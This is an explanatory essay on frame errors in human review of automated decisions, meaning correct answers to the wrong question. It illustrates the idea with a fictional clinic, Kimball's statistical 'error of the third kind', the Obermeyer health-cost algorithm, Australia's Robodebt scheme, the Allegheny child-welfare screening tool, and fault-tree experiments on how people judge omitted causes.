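# Framing errors in human oversight of AI decisions

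## What is a frame error, and how does it differ from a wrong answer?

In human oversight of AI decisions, a human reviewer can approve, change or reject what an AI system produces, before or after it takes effect. The reviewer usually checks whether the output is right. A frame error occurs when the system correctly answers a question that does not serve the purpose behind the decision, so this check can miss it. Statisticians and management scholars have written about such errors since the 1950s, mostly without computers in mind.

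A hypothetical clinic illustrates the difference. It has 100 appointments a day, and some patients miss theirs. The clinic buys a system that uses past attendance, age and distance to predict which patients will miss the next day's appointments. On a typical day the system flags 20 patients. A staff member checks each flagged patient's record to judge whether the prediction looks sound, then confirms or removes the flag. The clinic books a second patient into the slot of each patient whose flag is confirmed. The predictions are good. Of the 20 flagged patients, 16 miss their appointments, and 16 slots that would have been empty go to someone else.

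The clinic's purpose, though, is to get its patients seen. Suppose nine of the sixteen absent patients wanted to come but had no way to get there, and a taxi voucher would have brought them. The system correctly predicted that all nine would miss their appointments, and the reviewer agreed. Even a system that identified every absentee with no false alarms would have left these nine people at home, and each absence goes into the record the system uses to predict their next one.

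### The parts of a frame

A frame is the set of choices that determine what a decision is about: its purpose, its target, its options, the evidence allowed and the premises assumed. The target is the quantity or result that a system's builders set it to predict or bring about, which in the clinic is a missed appointment. This target is also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. The clinic cares about people who go without treatment, but it uses missed appointments because its booking software can count them. The option set is the courses of action that the system or the reviewer can choose from, which here are double-booking the slot and leaving it alone.

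An output error is a wrong answer to the question inside the frame. The clinic's system makes one whenever it flags a patient who then shows up. A careful reviewer might catch the error, for instance by noticing that the patient confirmed by phone that morning. A frame error is a frame that does not serve the purpose behind the decision, no matter how well anyone answers the question inside it. Any of the frame's five parts can be at fault.

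| Part of the frame | The clinic's choice | One way it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the doctors' hours full | A full day can leave out the same people every time |
| Target | Will this patient miss the appointment? | The clinic needs to know who would come if it offered help, and two patients with the same risk of absence can differ completely on that |
| Options | Double-book or do nothing | Transport, a reminder call and a home visit are all missing |
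| Evidence | Attendance history, age, distance | Patients have told the switchboard why they missed earlier visits, and neither the system nor the reviewer sees those notes |
| Premises | Past absences show how reliable a patient is | The bus route closed in spring, and the absences began then |

Fixing one part of the frame does not necessarily fix the rest. If the clinic adds taxi vouchers to its options but keeps the old target, it will send vouchers to people who simply forgot the date. Changing the target while keeping the two old options would let the clinic identify the people a taxi would help, but it would have no way to offer them one.

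Research on human oversight has focused more on automation bias than on frame errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, against other available evidence. A receptionist shows this bias by double-booking the slot of the patient who phoned that morning, but a receptionist without it can examine all 20 flags on their merits and still send nobody a taxi.

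### Errors of the third kind

In testing a hypothesis, statisticians distinguish between rejecting a hypothesis that is true, an error of the first kind, and failing to reject one that is false, an error of the second kind. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers brought him their data, and he admitted that the definition looked almost ludicrous. (The label was not new. Frederick Mosteller had used it in 1948 for rejecting a hypothesis correctly but for the wrong reason. Kimball's sense is the one that management scholars took up.)

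In his first example, an engineer studying corrosion wanted the mean and variance of a distribution of particle sizes. He showed a statistician nineteen numbers, running from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that his method could not register anything smaller. Estimating a normal distribution with its lower end cut off is a known problem, and the statistician, who was busy, gave him a reprint that solved it. The nineteen numbers were actually diameters the engineer had fixed himself, by choosing when to measure as the particles settled in a liquid. For each diameter, he had worked out what percentage of the particles exceeded it. Those percentages were the data, and they required a different method. The engineer discovered the mistake only because a figure he had computed fell far outside the range of a table in the reprint.

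Other cases in the paper depend on a premise that nobody examined. A geneticist comparing neutrons with gamma rays lowered his neutron doses by 7 per cent because the neutron source also gave off about that much gamma radiation. He still counted the mutations that the gamma rays had caused, and the statistician never asked what the "correction" consisted of. Another researcher telephoned a friend to ask how to test whether two correlations were equal, and the friend gave him the test for independent correlations. His correlations were not independent, because they came from the same observations and shared a variable. The friend learned this by chance when they met at a seminar.

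Kimball blamed these errors on poor communication. The researcher may think the statistician would not understand the subject, or may not want to take up his time, and the statistician does not ask. This explanation is plausible for Kimball's cases, where one more question would have revealed the real problem. The paper is weak evidence of how often such errors occur, since it rests on four consulting stories, mostly from his own experience. Kimball also saw that people hear about these errors only when somebody corrects them, so even a large collection of cases would not show how often they occur.

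In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994), the statistician David Hand put more of the blame on his own profession. He wrote that many statisticians do not work out what the researcher needs to ask, and instead pursue a question that is mathematically tractable. This differs from the cause Kimball gave and is close to what happened at the clinic, where missed appointments became the target in good part because they are easy to count and predict.

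Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, tried to express the idea mathematically. They defined the error as the probability of solving one problem when a different one needed solving, and proposed to study it by varying how a problem is represented and tracking how the value of the problem state changes. Kilmann and Mitroff (1979), in *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, compared picking a poor solution to taking the wrong branch of a decision tree, and defining the problem wrongly to choosing the wrong tree.

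The probability of solving the wrong problem cannot be a frequency, for the reason Kimball gave. Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, explained that the probabilities come from the decision maker's own feelings and beliefs about each competing viewpoint. In a simplified version, the clinic's manager might give 0.7 to "our problem is empty slots" and 0.3 to "our problem is patients who cannot get here". If she then acts on the first, she has, by her own estimate, a 0.3 chance of solving the wrong problem. This is a reasonable way to make a doubt explicit once somebody has it, but it doesn't help with a definition of the problem that nobody has thought of, because nobody can assign that definition a probability.

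A later attempt at quantification has the same gap. *A New Approach to Risk*, a paper co-written by Bea, who had investigated the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, divides the causes of failure in a complex system into technical ones (I) and organisational or human ones (E). The probability of failure then has three terms:

P(F) = P(F_I | E) P(E) + P(F_I | not E) P(not E) + P(F_E | E) P(E)

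The first two terms cover technical failure, with and without organisational trouble. The third covers failure that organisational trouble causes directly. The paper equates the error of the third kind with the probability that an analyst's formula stops after the second term. (The sum ignores cases where both kinds of failure happen together, but this doesn't affect the point.) Engineers had studied Piper Alpha intensively and made technical fixes before the disaster, but the investigation traced 80 per cent or more of the causes to people and organisations. Across this and similar disasters, by the paper's estimate, conventional analyses underestimated both the likelihood and the consequences of failure by factors of ten or more, and hence the expected risk by a factor of a hundred or more. Even if those factors are rough, the example shows that a calculation can be free of mistakes and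 still be far from the truth. But we can ask how likely an analyst is to omit the third term only if we already know about it.

### Frame blindness and the framing effect

In *Decision Traps* (1989), J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker, who study how managers decide, called the state of mind in which such errors happen "frame blindness". People in this state work within one frame without noticing that they could have used others. *Understand common “decision traps”*, a chapter in a later book for managers, repeats part of their list of ten traps, including solving the wrong problem because of frame blindness. Comparion's *Framing bias*, a help page for decision software, describes the trap as setting up a mental framework with little thought and so losing sight of the best options.

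Frame blindness and frame error often occur together, but either can occur alone. A clinic whose patients all live within walking distance might adopt the double-booking system without considering alternatives, and the frame would do no harm. A clinic that knows about the transport problem might double-book anyway because its funder pays by the filled slot. Advising its staff to "think more broadly" would not help, since they are not blind to the problem.

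A framing effect is a change in people's choices when the options stay the same and only their description differs. Despite the similar name, it is different from a frame error. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent took the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group took the certain option.

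In the clinic, a reviewer shows a framing effect if they double-book a slot on reading "80 per cent likely to miss" but leave it alone on reading "20 per cent likely to attend". The clinic can fix this by printing both figures, but the frame error would remain because neither wording mentions a taxi. You can also detect a framing effect without knowing what the decision is for, because the two choices contradict each other, whereas a reviewer working inside a wrong frame may be perfectly consistent.

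The boundary is not quite sharp, because Tversky and Kahneman use "decision frame" for a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice, which covers some of what a frame means here. In one experiment that went beyond wording, they gave people two choices at once, one between gains and one between losses. 73 per cent picked a pair of options that together offered a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent picked the pair that offered a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better on both counts. When another group saw the pairs already added up, everyone chose the better one. The first group had treated a single decision as two. That is a mistake about what the decision covers, so it looks much more like a frame error than the disease problem does.

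Looser writing mixes up frame errors and framing effects. *On better decision-making* (Taylor, 2005) reports a radio interview in which Schoemaker himself said that people often solve the wrong problem because they spend too little time defining it. His example was that most people who lose $50 in cash on the way to the theatre will still buy a $50 ticket, while most who lose the ticket will not buy another. This is closer to a framing effect, because the loss is the same in both cases. Conversely, an article in McKinsey Quarterly uses "framing effect" for a company that had asked the wrong strategic question. Experiments on framing effects are plentiful, so a reader who mistakes them for experiments on frame errors will think much more is known about frame errors than really is.

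### Can a frame be wrong?

Calling a frame wrong seems to require a correct statement of the problem to compare it with, and there may not be one. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that social policy problems have no definitive description. They reasoned that people in a pluralistic society disagree about what the public good is and what counts as fair, so a social policy can't be right or wrong in any meaningful sense. If the same is true of the clinic, a critic who says it solved the wrong problem is only saying that he would have preferred it to solve a different one.

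Hindsight adds to the suspicion. Kilmann and Mitroff illustrate problem definition with an anecdote about a hotel whose guests complain of long waits for the lifts. An engineer proposes faster or additional lifts, both very expensive. A consultant with a background in psychology suggests that the guests have nothing to do while they wait. The manager puts up mirrors by the lift doors and the complaints die down. New lifts would probably have ended the complaints too, but because the mirrors worked, the engineer seems to have had the wrong problem. If the mirrors had failed, the manager would seem to have had the wrong problem instead. Kilmann and Mitroff partly concede this when they say that right and wrong in this story may depend mainly on money. They also grant that no statistic can be used to identify the correct definition of a problem and that people can make only subjective estimates.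 Thirty years later, in *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, Mitroff and Silvers (2009) still claimed only that certain signals can warn people of a wrong problem, and that nobody can ever be sure.

There is a decent reply that does not need a neutral statement of the problem. A frame error is a mismatch between a frame and a purpose, so anyone who alleges one has to state the purpose and the facts that show the mismatch. The clinic says that it exists to get its patients seen, but some of them cannot travel, and nothing in the option set would bring them in. Anyone could have checked this on the day the clinic switched the system on, before any outcome was known. Kimball's cases pass the same test, since the engineer wanted the distribution of his particles, and one question about the nineteen numbers would have shown that the reprint could not provide it. The hotel case does not pass, because the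 engineer's frame would have served the manager's purpose, though at a higher price. It was an error only if the manager's budget ruled out new lifts.

This reply makes frame errors a matter of degree, because a frame can serve a purpose badly without failing it outright. The statistician John Tukey held that an approximate answer to the right question is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one. Hand wrote in a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics that he had never been entirely convinced, and the clinic example gives some reason to share his doubt. The better question is who would come if offered a taxi, but the clinic has never offered one and has no data on it. Acting on a poor guess might bring in fewer people than accurately predicting who will be absent and phoning them. A critic therefore has to show both that a better question exists and that somebody could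 have answered it well enough to matter.

The reply is harder to defend when people disagree about the purpose. "Get its patients seen" can be read in two ways. Suppose the clinic can afford either double-booking or taxis. Double-booking fills sixteen slots that would otherwise stand empty, and taxis bring in nine people. If the purpose is to see as many patients as possible, the double-booking frame serves it better, and the charge of frame error fails. The charge stands if the purpose is that no patient goes without care for lack of a lift. The sentence on the clinic's wall doesn't specify which purpose is meant. The finance manager may sincerely believe that a clinic with empty slots will close and then see nobody. Patients who wait an hour when two people turn up for one slot also have a view about what the clinic should prioritise.

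A reviewer can try to settle the matter by appealing to a higher purpose, such as the health of the district, but people can dispute that purpose too. Purpose is also part of the frame. If the contract defines the system's purpose as "reduce empty slots", the system has no fault by that standard. Appealing to a declared purpose therefore works only where somebody has the authority to declare it and has declared it precisely enough to rule something out. Many organisations prefer to keep their statements of purpose vague so that people with different aims can work together. In those cases Rittel and Webber are right, and calling the frame an error means taking a side. A reviewer can still usefully report which purpose the frame serves and who loses by it.

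## Where have people reviewed a system's decisions and missed a wrong frame?

The clinic example is fictional and was built to contain a frame error, so the error is easy to find. Real cases take more work, because somebody has to establish what the system computed, what each reviewer looked at and when anyone objected. Researchers and public inquiries have done this for a few systems. In an American care programme and an Australian debt-recovery scheme, people reviewed decisions for years without the frame changing. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania did notice that the system assessed something different from what they were assessing, but this did little to change what the system assessed.

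### Health need measured in dollars

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Places are limited, so hospitals buy software that ranks patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had scores, insurance claims and medical records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient was.

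The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme. For patients from the 55th percentile up, it showed the doctor some details from the records and asked whether the patient would benefit. The programme was meant to find the sickest patients, but the software predicted which patients would cost the most.

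The scores predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But the Black patients were sicker, with 26 per cent more chronic conditions around the threshold for automatic identification. This is because the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, by about $1,800 a year in this sample, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care. An auditor who compared predicted with actual cost would have found little wrong, even after splitting the results by race.

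*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates the effect of a better target in two ways. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until no such swap was possible. The Black share of the patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, the figures given in the abstract. The researchers also trained new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the target was total cost, and nearly double that, 26.7 per cent, when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second comparison is the better guide to what a hospital would get by changing the target, because the simulation never replaced a White patient with a sicker White one.

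The doctors' part in this is the most relevant finding for human oversight. Among the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The researchers worked out what would have happened if the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each score band, with no doctor's judgement at all, and got 18.3 per cent. The gap between the two figures is well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band would have given 26.9 per cent. So the doctors corrected little or none of the error, even though the hospital had asked them something close to the right question. (Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as where a patient received primary care, so the figures don't isolate the doctors' choices completely.)

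It is fairly clear what each layer of review examined. The industry judged such products by how well they predicted spending, and this one predicted it well. The doctors considered one patient at a time, and they could not tell from a single file that Black patients with the same score tended to be sicker. The software also did not prompt them about anyone below the 55th percentile.

Health systems described these programmes as help for people with complex health needs, and cost fails as a target by that standard. The hospital's contracts rewarded it for keeping spending down, so saving money may have been the real purpose. Even then, the hospital should have cared about the costs that extra help could prevent, such as emergency visits, and total cost is a poor measure of those. Cost was attractive mainly because the claims data already contained it. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*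 (2019) concludes more generally that convenient proxies that seem to work can be an important source of bias.

The researchers, who were outside the chain of review, were the first to publish doubts about this product, and their work had some effect. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it then tested a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. In October 2019 New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, demanding that it show the product did not discriminate or stop using it. The software hospitals have used since then is much less well documented, so the 84 per cent figure is best read as a test result and doesn't show that patients received different care.

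### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what recipients earn each fortnight, but tax records give a total for the year. From 2015 to 2019 the government ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, that compared the two. If a recipient had not supplied better figures, the system spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights, a step called income averaging. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that when the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent a debt notice without human oversight.

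Suppose a claimant earned $26,000 over 13 fortnights, at $2,000 each, then lost her job and earned nothing over the next 13, when she drew benefits. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
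| What she received in benefits | Nothing | $500 |
| What averaging says she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | Not claimed | $50 |

Averaging credits her with $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income. An income of $1,000 would entitle her to only $50, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight and a total debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

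A checker can go through the calculation and find every line correct. The tax office did record $26,000, a twenty-sixth of that is $1,000, the reduction is $450, and 13 times $450 is $5,850. The mistake is treating an annual total as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight. To raise a lawful debt, the department had to establish her income in the fortnights when she claimed, which the annual total can't do. In the terms of the clinic's table, the evidence was at fault, and so was the premise that people earn the same amount all year round. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that this premise is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially unlikely to hold for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

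From the claimant's side, $5,850 is a wrong answer, and hence an output error, and her payslips would prove it. But the department could cancel her debt on seeing them, record an ordinary correction and go on averaging everyone else's income. Many people could not have produced their payslips anyway, since the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year.

Some officials did notice the frame. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advice that raised the legal problem. Early in 2015 the Department of Human Services, which was to run the scheme, passed this on to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, and told him that averaging would require legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet still relied on averaging but no longer mentioned the need for legislation. The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government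 during Robodebt inception* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission into the scheme found Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why that had changed. He rejected the finding completely.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) explained part of the disappearance. The commission had investigated six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. One was Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services. The commission concluded that he had intentionally misled officers of the policy department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. According to Information Age, he knew about the 2014 advice. The commission made no finding of corruption against Morrison. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that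 it attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

The next serious chance to catch the error came in 2017, after many recipients had complained. The Department of Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. In his report that April, he called for clearer letters and more help for recipients. He also said he was satisfied, after a review of the system's rules, that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. This is nearly the same as the checker's verdict on the $5,850. Carelessness alone doesn't explain his conclusion, because the anti-corruption commission's second finding was that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled him during this inquiry.

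Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, did examine the frame. From March 2017 he ruled in several cases that an averaged figure did not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services didn't appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, the department could lose each case and keep using averaging. In 2018 the department's head also raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with its chief lawyer. Averaging continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that an averaged figure could not support a debt.

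By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that a $1.2 billion settlement was reached in 2020. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came to be used in government debt recovery. In the preface to the commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

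The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings. Wider reform has been slow. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from November 2026, says the government had set no date for draft rules on automated decisions, although consultation ended in January 2025. An independent member of parliament had introduced her own bill that September. The same report describes a tool that decides how much home care older Australians receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct the result.

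### Workers who noticed the system's question

The child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener hears the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate, which staff call "screening in". A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both have also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which computes it from administrative records such as past referrals and criminal history.

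*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) described the original version of the tool, which estimated the probability of another call to the hotline about each child and the probability that the county would later remove the child from home. The screener saw the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and only a supervisor could decline it.

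For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, so some screeners saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores and looked at 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. The screeners clearly took the tool into account. Among cases that should have been labelled mandatory, the share they screened in rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after it. They didn't follow the tool blindly, though. They screened in 66 per cent of the cases it marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. Where the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of the cases whose true score was higher, against about 30 per cent of the others.

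This is good evidence that people can catch output errors in real, high-stakes work. It doesn't directly test the frame, because the researchers counted a score as wrong when it differed from what the same model would have computed from correct inputs. A worker who fully agreed with how the model calculates risk would have scored well. The study includes one outside check, which is whether the county later offered services. When workers investigated cases with understated scores in the 11 to 15 range, the county did so in more than half of them, compared with 15 per cent of the other cases in that range. But this outcome also depends on a colleague's decision.

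For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's office. The workers said they were deciding whether a child was safe now or in the near future, whereas the tool predicted events over two years. One screener said the risk of removal within two years sometimes did not feel very relevant to the decision at hand. A supervisor worried that colleagues would read "risk" as immediate danger, which the score did not measure.

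A screener identified only as C6 pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so the agency's involvement itself raises the risk that the tool predicts. Workers also described parents in custody disputes who repeatedly report each other. Each call adds to the record and raises the score, whether or not the child is in danger.

The workers thought the frame was wrong, but the county had chosen the longer horizon deliberately, to make screeners think beyond the immediate allegation. In 2018 a deputy director complained that they were reluctant to do so. Calling the longer horizon an error therefore means taking a side in a dispute about purpose, and some of the workers themselves thought the longer view usefully complemented their own. C6's objection is harder to dismiss. If the county wants to know how much danger a child faces, a target that partly records the county's own past decisions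 is a doubtful measure, whichever horizon the county prefers.

The workers' doubts had little effect. They knew that an analytics team met every month to discuss how often they overrode mandatory cases, and some admitted to agreeing with a score against their own judgement. The override form had a box for comments on the tool, but several workers gave up using it. One said, "we are told why we're wrong". Another screener claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the score, but the researchers saw the screener do so when a high score appeared. In 2018 the county had added the type of allegation to the tool's inputs, at the workers' request, and removed public welfare records, but the tool still predicted removal.

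Since then, public criticism has focused more on discrimination than on the target. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's scores alone would have been. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found little change in disparities after the launch, but they compared the hotline with its own past. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker objected to the evidence the tool uses, saying that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". In January 2023, the Associated Press reported in *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* that federal lawyers were looking into possible discrimination against families with disabilities. The inquiry had still produced no public findings by July 2026, according to PMC Intelligence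 Desk's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), but that is an unsigned newsletter that campaigns against such tools, so I would want a better source before relying on it.

### What the hotline workers had

The hotline workers had information that the model did not. They could hear the caller, ask questions and judge why the call had come in. In one case, a screener knew that the father whose record seemed to be driving up the score was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers could also open the underlying records, so they could see the correct history when the tool was using a faulty one.

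This can't be the whole difference, because the hospital doctors had such information too. They knew their patients, and the hospital showed them extra details. But they lacked a comparison across patients like the researchers'. The father in jail is visible in a single case, while the gap between cost and illness appears only when someone sorts thousands of patients by score and counts their conditions.

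The workers also had their own question to answer, whether a child was safe, which predated the tool. They could sense when the score measured something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that having learned the job without a score helped. This is plausible, but in the later interviews four of the nine screeners said they had never done their current job without the tool, and awareness of the mismatch was still common. Professional training, or talking to callers all day, may matter as much. The open office probably helped too, since workers discussed puzzling scores with whoever sat nearby.

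In Robodebt, the person with the best information was the claimant, who knew which months she had worked. She could dispute her own debt, but she had no say over the method. No member of staff had to look at her circumstances before the notice went out. The officials who did understand the legal problem lacked neither information nor a clear question, so giving them more of either would not have helped. They needed a way to make the answer count, and they needed their colleagues not to mislead the people who were asking. (Reviewers' formal powers are a subject of their own.)

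The advantages I've listed are hypotheses, because they come from comparing three cases that differ in almost everything. The evidence also differs in kind. Kawakami and colleagues asked the hotline workers what they thought of the target, whereas the hospital study inferred the doctors' behaviour from enrolment figures. Some doctors may have complained about the cost score without anyone recording it.

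### How common are such errors?

Three cases can't show how common frame errors are. I chose these because they are well documented, which is due to unusual circumstances. A hospital gave researchers its data, a Royal Commission could compel officials to produce documents, and a county let academics sit beside its staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that technical faults like Allegheny's are common and that openness about them is rare. The same is probably true of frame errors, though their frequency is a guess. Kimball's point about undiscovered errors applies here too. But systems with sound frames don't lead to royal commissions, so these cases could equally make frame errors look more common than they are.

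The cases do show that a wrong frame can survive several layers of review at organisations with plenty of competent people, and that it can affect a great many decisions. How common such errors are therefore depends on whether one counts systems or decisions. In Robodebt, a single wrong frame affected more than 400,000 people. If only one system in a hundred has a seriously wrong frame, the share of affected decisions could be much higher or much lower than one per cent, depending on how many decisions that system makes.

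To estimate a rate, someone would have to draw systems at random from a complete list, write down what each is for before looking at its results, and examine its frame whether or not anyone had complained. Australia does not yet have such a list. In November 2026, the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, recommended publishing one.

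## Why do people fail to notice what a frame leaves out?

The doctors, officials and call screeners in these cases worked under contracts, legal advice and managers, and in Robodebt some officials misled others, so it is hard to say how much the way people think contributed to the failures. Psychologists have studied that thinking largely in isolation, mostly in experiments where nobody gained anything by overlooking what mattered. Participants usually answered a question themselves instead of reviewing somebody else's answer, and none of the studies below involved an AI system. The studies still show several distinct ways in which a competent person can work from an incomplete or mistaken description of a problem and notice nothing wrong.

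### Possibilities missing from the list

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how something might fail. It begins with the failure, such as a car that won't start, and branches into possible causes, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, which branch again into more specific ones. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when whole branches are missing. The figures used here come from a later account of the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

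One group of college students saw a tree with six named branches, and two smaller groups saw trees with only three of the six. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. All the trees had a category called "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover everything. If the students who saw a short tree had allowed for what was missing, they would have added the missing branches' share to that category.

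| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | absent |
| Starting system | 19.5% | absent | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | absent |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | absent | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | absent |
| Mischief | 5.1% | absent | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
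| "All other" if the missing share had moved there | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who could see the branches missing from the first short tree gave them 39 percentage points. Students who saw the short tree put only about 6 of those points under "all other problems". With the second short tree, they put about 15 of 53 points there. They gave the rest to the causes still listed, so the battery's share, for instance, rose from 26 per cent to 43. In a follow-up study, people who saw a short tree also judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely.

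Fischhoff and his co-authors repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and sixteen saw the first short one. The first group assigned 6.0 per cent to "all other problems" and the second assigned 21.5 per cent, when it should have assigned 44.1. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students. But the mechanics may have been more sensitive than that suggests, because they moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same short tree moved 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics are too small to be sure. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

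Researchers disagree about why people underestimate the causes that a fault tree leaves out, and the answer matters for anyone designing a review form. One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Without the missing branches to prompt them, people think of fewer examples. A second explanation is ambiguity. A loose wire could belong to the battery, the starter or the ignition, so a student who sees no ignition branch may file it under "battery" without having forgotten anything. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, and conclude that anything absent must be rare. That would be a sensible inference from a source they trust, and a clear warning that the list was unreliable might be enough to prevent it.

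In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was. In separate observations, they looked at how people came up with causes, to isolate availability, and how people sorted causes into categories, to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad threat to fault-tree estimates, and ambiguity made matters worse wherever the tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though the participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like. So a warning that a list is incomplete probably does little by itself, since people still have to think of the missing items.

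In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation: people start by spreading the probability evenly over whatever categories they see, then adjust too little. An even share is about 14 per cent with seven categories and 25 per cent with four. The students gave "all other problems" a little over half of an even share on both the full tree and the first short tree, which fits the explanation well. On the second short tree they gave it about nine-tenths, which fits less well. If Fox and Clemen are right, the estimates from the full tree are distorted too, and the "correct" figures in the last row of the table can be used only to check whether the students' estimates are consistent, not to learn why cars actually fail to start.

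Adding the missing items to a list can also lead people to overestimate them, because spelling out a possibility makes it seem more likely. In an experiment on a fictional missing person, 32 men with experience of planning searches estimated the chance that the person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways this could have happened gave it a higher probability than those who first considered scenarios inside the area.

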